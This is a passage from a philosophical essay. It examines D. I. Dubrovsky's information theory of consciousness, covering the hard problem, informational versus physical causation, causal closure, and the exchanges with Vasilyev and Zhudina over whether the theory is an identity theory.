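Dubrovsky could find better arguments elsewhere in the collection. Gusev argues that if zombies are conceivable, then experience has no physical effects, since a zombie does everything a person does without it. But he finds it much more plausible that pain makes people pull their hands away than that zombies are conceivable, so he rejects zombies. Gusev and another contributor, Maxim Gorbachev, also discuss the "anti-zombies" of the British philosopher Keith Frankish. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that is conscious but has no non-physical properties. This idea seems as free of contradiction as that of a zombie. Yet zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because if a purely physical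 duplicate is conscious, then the physical facts are enough for consciousness, and no duplicate could lack it. So either one of the two is not really conceivable, or something can be conceivable without being possible.

These arguments may protect materialism, but they do not close the explanatory gap. Konstantin Morozov, also writing in *Zombies*, separates Chalmers's argument from a weaker one, which concludes only that nobody yet understands why the physical facts come with experience. Frankish's anti-zombie argument does not refute the weaker argument. If people knew why brain processes come with experience, they could tell whether the zombie or the anti-zombie was impossible.

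### Awareness or experience?

Zhudina thinks that Dubrovsky and Chalmers are talking past each other. Chalmers has two concepts of the mental, a phenomenal one for how a state feels and a psychological one for what it does. His general term for the psychological side is "awareness", which means having access to information that one can use to control behaviour. He thinks that awareness always accompanies experience but can also occur without it.

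Zhudina argues that Dubrovsky's "subjective reality" corresponds to awareness. Her best evidence is his 2018 definition of subjective reality as information that the brain has made active and that controls other information processes, the organs of the body and behaviour. Explaining awareness is one of the easy problems, so she concludes that Dubrovsky offers a solution to an easy problem. She counts it in his favour that he approaches the problem from the first-person side.

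Zhudina finds that Chalmers and Dubrovsky use other words differently too. Chalmers's information is an abstract structure, while Dubrovsky's is a process inside a particular organism. On qualia, she cites Dubrovsky's reading of Nagel's phrase "what it is like" as asking what it is like to be in the state of a creature experiencing a given quale. She takes him to be asking whether the creature has access to certain information and can use it. This seems unfair, because he mentions experience but not access.

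Dubrovsky would not accept that he has solved only an easy problem, since he considers the division between easy and hard problems artificial. But in his response to Vasilyev, he allows that it has one use, which is to state the real problem of consciousness briefly against the reductionists. He could hardly say this if he meant only awareness by "subjective reality". He also treats "qualia" and "the phenomenal" as near-synonyms of "subjective reality", and he attacks Dennett for leaving subjective reality out. So Zhudina is probably wrong about what Dubrovsky is trying to explain.

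In 2019 Dubrovsky wrote that the question of how subjective reality originated is equivalent to the question of what it is for. Zhudina rightly accepts that he has an answer to the evolutionary question, but denies that it also explains why information is experienced. Biologists normally treat such questions separately. The need to circulate blood explains why animals evolved hearts, and physiology explains how a contracting muscle can pump it. Dubrovsky offers the first kind of explanation for experience and expects neuroscience to supply the second. Anyone who understands how the heart's muscle and valves work can see that blood must flow, but nobody has yet shown in the same way that a brain that recodes its information for a self must feel anything.

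## Whether experience can cause anything as information

A thirsty person reaches for a glass, and it seems obvious that the thirst made the arm move. But a physiologist can trace the movement back through muscles and nerves to activity in the brain without ever mentioning how thirst feels. Dubrovsky's second main question is how conscious states can act on the body when they have no mass or energy. Philosophers call this the problem of mental causation, and a short argument makes it pressing:

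1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Experiences are not physical.
3. Bodily movements do not regularly have two separate causes, each of them sufficient.
4. Therefore, experiences do not cause bodily movements.

The first premise is the causal closure of the physical. A sufficient cause needs no help from anything else to produce its effect. The third premise rules out "overdetermination", as when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. It would be odd if every voluntary movement had two sufficient causes in this way.

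The conclusion is epiphenomenalism. Identity theorists avoid it by denying the second premise, because they think experiences are brain states. Interactionists deny the first, because they think something non-physical affects the brain. Dubrovsky also denies the first premise and accepts the second, but he does not believe that the mind exists apart from the brain.

### The student who comes when called

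Dubrovsky's example is a student who comes when a teacher calls. The student would also have come if the teacher had used other words or another signal. These signals differ physically but have the same effect, so Dubrovsky concludes that the effect depends on the information and on a code the student has learned, not on the sound. The same words would not bring a student who didn't know the language.

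Dubrovsky calls this informational causation. In 2025 he wrote that in ordinary physical causation the physical properties of the cause fix the effect by themselves, while in informational causation the organism must also have acquired a link between the signal and its meaning. His simplest case is the conditioned reflex. A bell makes a dog salivate only after the dog has learned to connect it with food, and a light could have worked as well. Marinosyan (2025) sympathetically restates the point in *The Significance of D.I. Dubrovsky's Information Theory of Consciousness*, writing that physically different signals can have the same effect if they carry the same information.

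For Dubrovsky, mental causation is informational causation in which the cause is a conscious state. When someone decides to move a hand, the decision has a carrier in the brain and sets off a motor programme. One thought can also cause another. Suppose thought B has carrier Y and thought C has carrier Z. In his response to Vasilyev, Dubrovsky writes that the step from B to C is the change from Y to Z, and that mental causation can mean nothing else. He does not think this breaks any law of physics. Physical laws still apply to the carriers, but they do not explain why a friend did what one asked, or what caused the world economic crisis.

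He also thinks philosophers should pay more attention to extreme cases. Some yogis can change their heart rate at will. In Lyon in 177, the slave Blandina endured torture from morning to evening and would not renounce Christianity, although her torturers worked in relays. Such cases make it hard to believe that convictions have no effect on the body. But an identity theorist can say that Blandina's conviction was a state of her brain, and an epiphenomenalist can say that the brain state caused her to endure while the feeling merely accompanied it.

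Vasilyev noted in 2009 that Dubrovsky and Chalmers both treat qualia as information. He saw mental causation as the point on which they differ, because Dubrovsky holds that qualia have a real effect on the organism. Chalmers's position is less settled than this suggests. He separated how a state feels from what it does, which made it easy to explain behaviour without mentioning feeling, but he left open whether experience has effects of its own.

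Russell's view of matter would let Chalmers give experience a causal role while keeping the physical world causally closed. If experience belongs to the inner nature of physical things, it is already present in whatever physical causes do. Chalmers would still face the combination problem.

### Vasilyev's dilemma

In the endnote to his 2009 book, Vasilyev asked whether informational causation is only physical causation at a higher level or something distinct from it, that is, whether qualia have any causal power beyond that of the neural codes that carry them. If they do, Dubrovsky has to reconcile this with causal closure; otherwise, it is hard to say why anyone needs qualia. Vasilyev had the impression that Dubrovsky leaned towards saying they have no such power.

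Dubrovsky quoted the objection in full and answered it part by part. His reply is undated, but he cites publications from 2010 and describes his 1980 book as thirty years old, so he probably wrote it in 2010 or soon after. It is unclear where the reply first appeared. A version with a longer title is on pages 140–183 of his 2019 collection.

Dubrovsky answers the first question by saying that informational causation is something in its own right, because scientists describe and explain it using different principles from those they use for physical causation. He adds that nobody can establish what exists without examining how people know it. This is reasonable advice about method, but two explanations can use different principles and still be about the same cause. A doctor may say that a patient fainted from fear, or that the patient's blood pressure dropped, without supposing that the fainting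 had two independent causes.

Dubrovsky thinks the question about extra causal power is badly put, because Vasilyev does not say what it would mean for a quale to "exceed" its code. Dubrovsky says that the same quale can have different codes, one of which may produce a larger effect than another, and that the same code may do more in a different functional context. But Vasilyev was asking whether, on a single occasion, the quale does anything that its own code does not. Dubrovsky's account of how one thought causes another implies that it doesn't, since the step from B to C is the step from Y to Z.

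Vasilyev supposed that Dubrovsky accepted causal closure, and Dubrovsky says this was wrong. On why anyone needs qualia, Dubrovsky argues that the same reasoning would make all information superfluous, and he accuses Vasilyev of blurring the distinction between the physical and the functional. That accusation would matter if Vasilyev had left out some function that experience performs, but Vasilyev was asking why any function requires experience.

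### What "physical" means

Dubrovsky attacks a stronger version of closure than the argument needs. He takes Vasilyev to claim that every event in the world has a sufficient physical cause. His counterexamples are the Big Bang, which had no earlier physical cause, and entangled quantum particles, whose correlations do not look like physical causation. But the first premise covers only physical events that have causes. An uncaused Big Bang is therefore not an exception, and an economic crisis could be one only if it counts as a physical event. The movement of the student's legs is a physical event. Dubrovsky would need to find a movement, or a nerve impulse leading to it, whose physical causes were insufficient. Quantum chance would not help him unless experience changed the odds set by physical conditions.

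Cherezova (2023), in *Rejection of a Strong Form of the Causal Closure Principles*, argues that more moderate versions of causal closure may be compatible with an emergentist account of mental causation, on which the mind is a new feature of complex systems. For example, one could hold that every physical event has some physical cause, without claiming that this cause is always sufficient. An experience could then contribute as well. This would suit Dubrovsky, but he would have to say what the experience contributes beyond its carrier.

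Dubrovsky has a better case when he complains that analytic philosophers, including Searle, Dennett, Chalmers and Vasilyev, use the word "physical" without analysing it. Searle, for instance, insists that consciousness is irreducibly subjective, but also calls it a physical property of the brain in the way that being liquid is a property of a system of molecules. Dubrovsky thinks Searle leaves out subjective reality as soon as he tries to explain how it causes anything.

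He gives Herbert Feigl credit for at least attempting to define "physical" in 1958. In Feigl's broad sense, something is physical if people can describe it in a language based on publicly shared observation. In his narrow sense, something is physical if it falls under the concepts and laws that are in principle enough to explain inorganic processes. Brain cells are clearly physical in the broad sense, but biologists disagree with some philosophers about whether physics and chemistry could fully explain them.

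Dubrovsky ties the word "physical" to the actual science of physics, which he expects to change but not to take over every object and every method of explanation. He therefore says that the carriers of thoughts are not physical in the exact sense, because they are biological, functional systems, even though they have physical parts. If he is right, closure is easy to refute, since nerve cells make muscles contract. But a knee-jerk reflex would refute it just as well, and that reflex can be explained without experience. For the argument to be about experience, "physical" has to be used broadly enough to include nerve cells. Vasilyev's question then still applies, because the nerve cells may be sufficient for the movement.

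Abramov says that Dubrovsky has done more than his opponents to clarify the term "physical", but still not enough. The 1980 book spends about 90 pages on it without settling whether mass and a definite location are essential to being physical. Abramov points out that a photon has no mass and is still physical. So having no mass would not be enough to make a conscious state non-physical.

### Vasilyev's alternative

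Vasilyev's theory of "local interactionism" was meant to keep both causal closure and the causal power of qualia. He argued that every event has a physical cause, but that the same immediate cause can have different effects in people with different pasts. In his view, private mental states such as memories preserve a person's past, and the brain needs them to produce behaviour that takes individual experience into account. Dubrovsky objects that a stored memory is not experienced until someone recalls it, and that plants and single cells also have histories and a kind of memory. He also thinks Vasilyev never explains how something non-physical moves a body. This last objection is fair, but it also applies to Dubrovsky if information has any effect beyond those of its carrier.

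Dubrovsky considers Vasilyev a prisoner of physicalism, partly because Vasilyev speculates about quantum effects in the brain. But *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation* describes Vasilyev's argument as part of an anti-physicalist tradition that began with Saul Kripke and Nagel in the 1970s. Dubrovsky and Vasilyev also disagree about free will, which Vasilyev thinks is an illusion and a separate matter from mental causation. Dubrovsky replies that if free will is an illusion, the physical past determined every word of Vasilyev's book, and Vasilyev was not really its author. Vasilyev is right to separate the two questions, because pain could make people pull their hands away even if nobody had free will.

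### Is it an identity theory?

In 2025 *Filosofskie Nauki* published an exchange between Dubrovsky and Zhudina (vol. 68, no. 5). Her article on his theory of mental causation (pp. 143–159) directly follows his reply. He knew her from his lectures on consciousness at Moscow State University the previous academic year, in which she took an active part. According to Dubrovsky, she calls his theory "close to" the identity theory in one place and an identity theory in others.

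Zhudina had already argued for this reading in 2024, citing the one-to-one match between conscious states and their carriers. She thinks the simplest explanation is that there is one state, which looks like nerve activity from outside and like information in "pure" form from within. She considers it an advantage that this solves the problem of mental causation. If thirst is a brain state, it moves the arm in whatever way that brain state does. Similarly, if thoughts are brain processes, people control their own brain processes when they control their thoughts, as Dubrovsky claims.

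She also argues that if conscious states were not identical with brain processes, a scientist studying the brain would learn nothing about how a particular person perceives an object. This argument is less convincing, because a historian can learn what someone wrote by studying marks on paper, even though the message and the marks are different.

Dubrovsky objects that Zhudina infers identity from embodiment too quickly. He agrees that no mental state exists without a brain process, but says this does not make them identical. Logically, he is right. A poem needs a copy or a memory to carry it, but it can survive the loss of any one copy, so it isn't identical with that copy. He adds that subjective reality is "virtual" and has no mass or spatial properties, whereas brain processes have both. Things with different properties cannot be identical.

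This argument works only if conscious states really lack those properties. They might only seem to, because if people are unaware of the carrier, as Dubrovsky's own theory holds, a person whose experience was a brain process would not notice its location or mass.

He also criticizes Zhudina for ignoring analytic philosophers who reject the identity theory, including Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Donald Davidson. These philosophers only partly support him. Putnam and Fodor argued that creatures with different brains could share a type of mental state, so pain in general is not one type of brain process. But each particular pain could still be a particular physical event. Davidson thought it was, and so did Fodor in the 1974 article that Dubrovsky cites. Zhudina's argument depends only on this weaker kind of identity, which the invariance principle does not rule out.

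Dubrovsky could refuse even that, but he would then need another way to give experience causal power. In 2017 Abramov asked whether Dubrovsky was a dualist or a strict monist, since Dubrovsky calls himself a materialist but treats the mental as irreducible and able to change the physical world. The question is hard to answer because Dubrovsky draws on both positions. He explains a thought's effects through its carrier, as an identity theorist would, but argues that this is not physical causation because the thought differs from its carrier.

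### A second kind of cause?

The case for informational causation rests on the invariance principle, which shows only that a particular physical signal is not necessary for its effect. For example, the student would also have come if the teacher had beckoned instead of speaking. But closure is a claim about sufficient causes, and the sound could be sufficient without being necessary, just as a match can start a fire that a lighter could also have started.

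Dubrovsky also argues that the sound was not sufficient because the student had to know the language. The sound alone was not sufficient, but the student's knowledge had left traces in the brain that were present when the teacher spoke. The sound together with the student's brain and body may well have been sufficient. The long history of the code explains how the brain came to be that way, just as the history of a lock explains why a certain key opens it. But the code's history does not have to act again each time the teacher speaks.

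A vending machine has the same structure. It releases the same drink for coins or a card, which have little in common physically, and the best explanation in both cases is that the customer paid. But each time, a chain of physical events inside the machine is enough to release the drink. Few people would conclude that payment is a separate kind of causation. Abramov raised a similar worry, asking how many kinds of causation there would be if Dubrovsky were right, and whether ecological, technical and social causation would also count.

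A better way to defend Dubrovsky is to think of a cause as whatever makes the difference to an effect. The student would still have come if the teacher had said the same thing in a lower voice, but not if the teacher had said "stay there" at the same volume. The meaning made the difference, unlike many details of the sound. In this sense information is a real cause, and an explanation that mentioned only sound waves and nerve cells would miss a pattern that holds across many kinds of signal. Dubrovsky can hold this view without denying closure, because meaning can make a difference even when each particular event has a sufficient physical cause.

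Dubrovsky cites the Russian philosopher A. Z. Chernyak, who separates the question of what makes something mental a participant in causal relations from the question of how it can influence the world. The invariance principle helps with the first question, since it shows why the content of a message belongs in the explanation. It doesn't show that the content has any influence beyond that of its carriers.

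Even a full defence of informational causation would not settle whether experience itself causes anything. Dubrovsky reserves the term "mental cause" for conscious states, but he accepts that unconscious psychological states can also be causes and act "in the dark". These states also have codes, and their effects also depend on information. To show that experience itself matters, he would have to compare cases in which the same information is present with and without experience. On his theory, the brain recodes the information for the self only in the cases with experience. That difference in the brain might be enough to explain any difference in behaviour.
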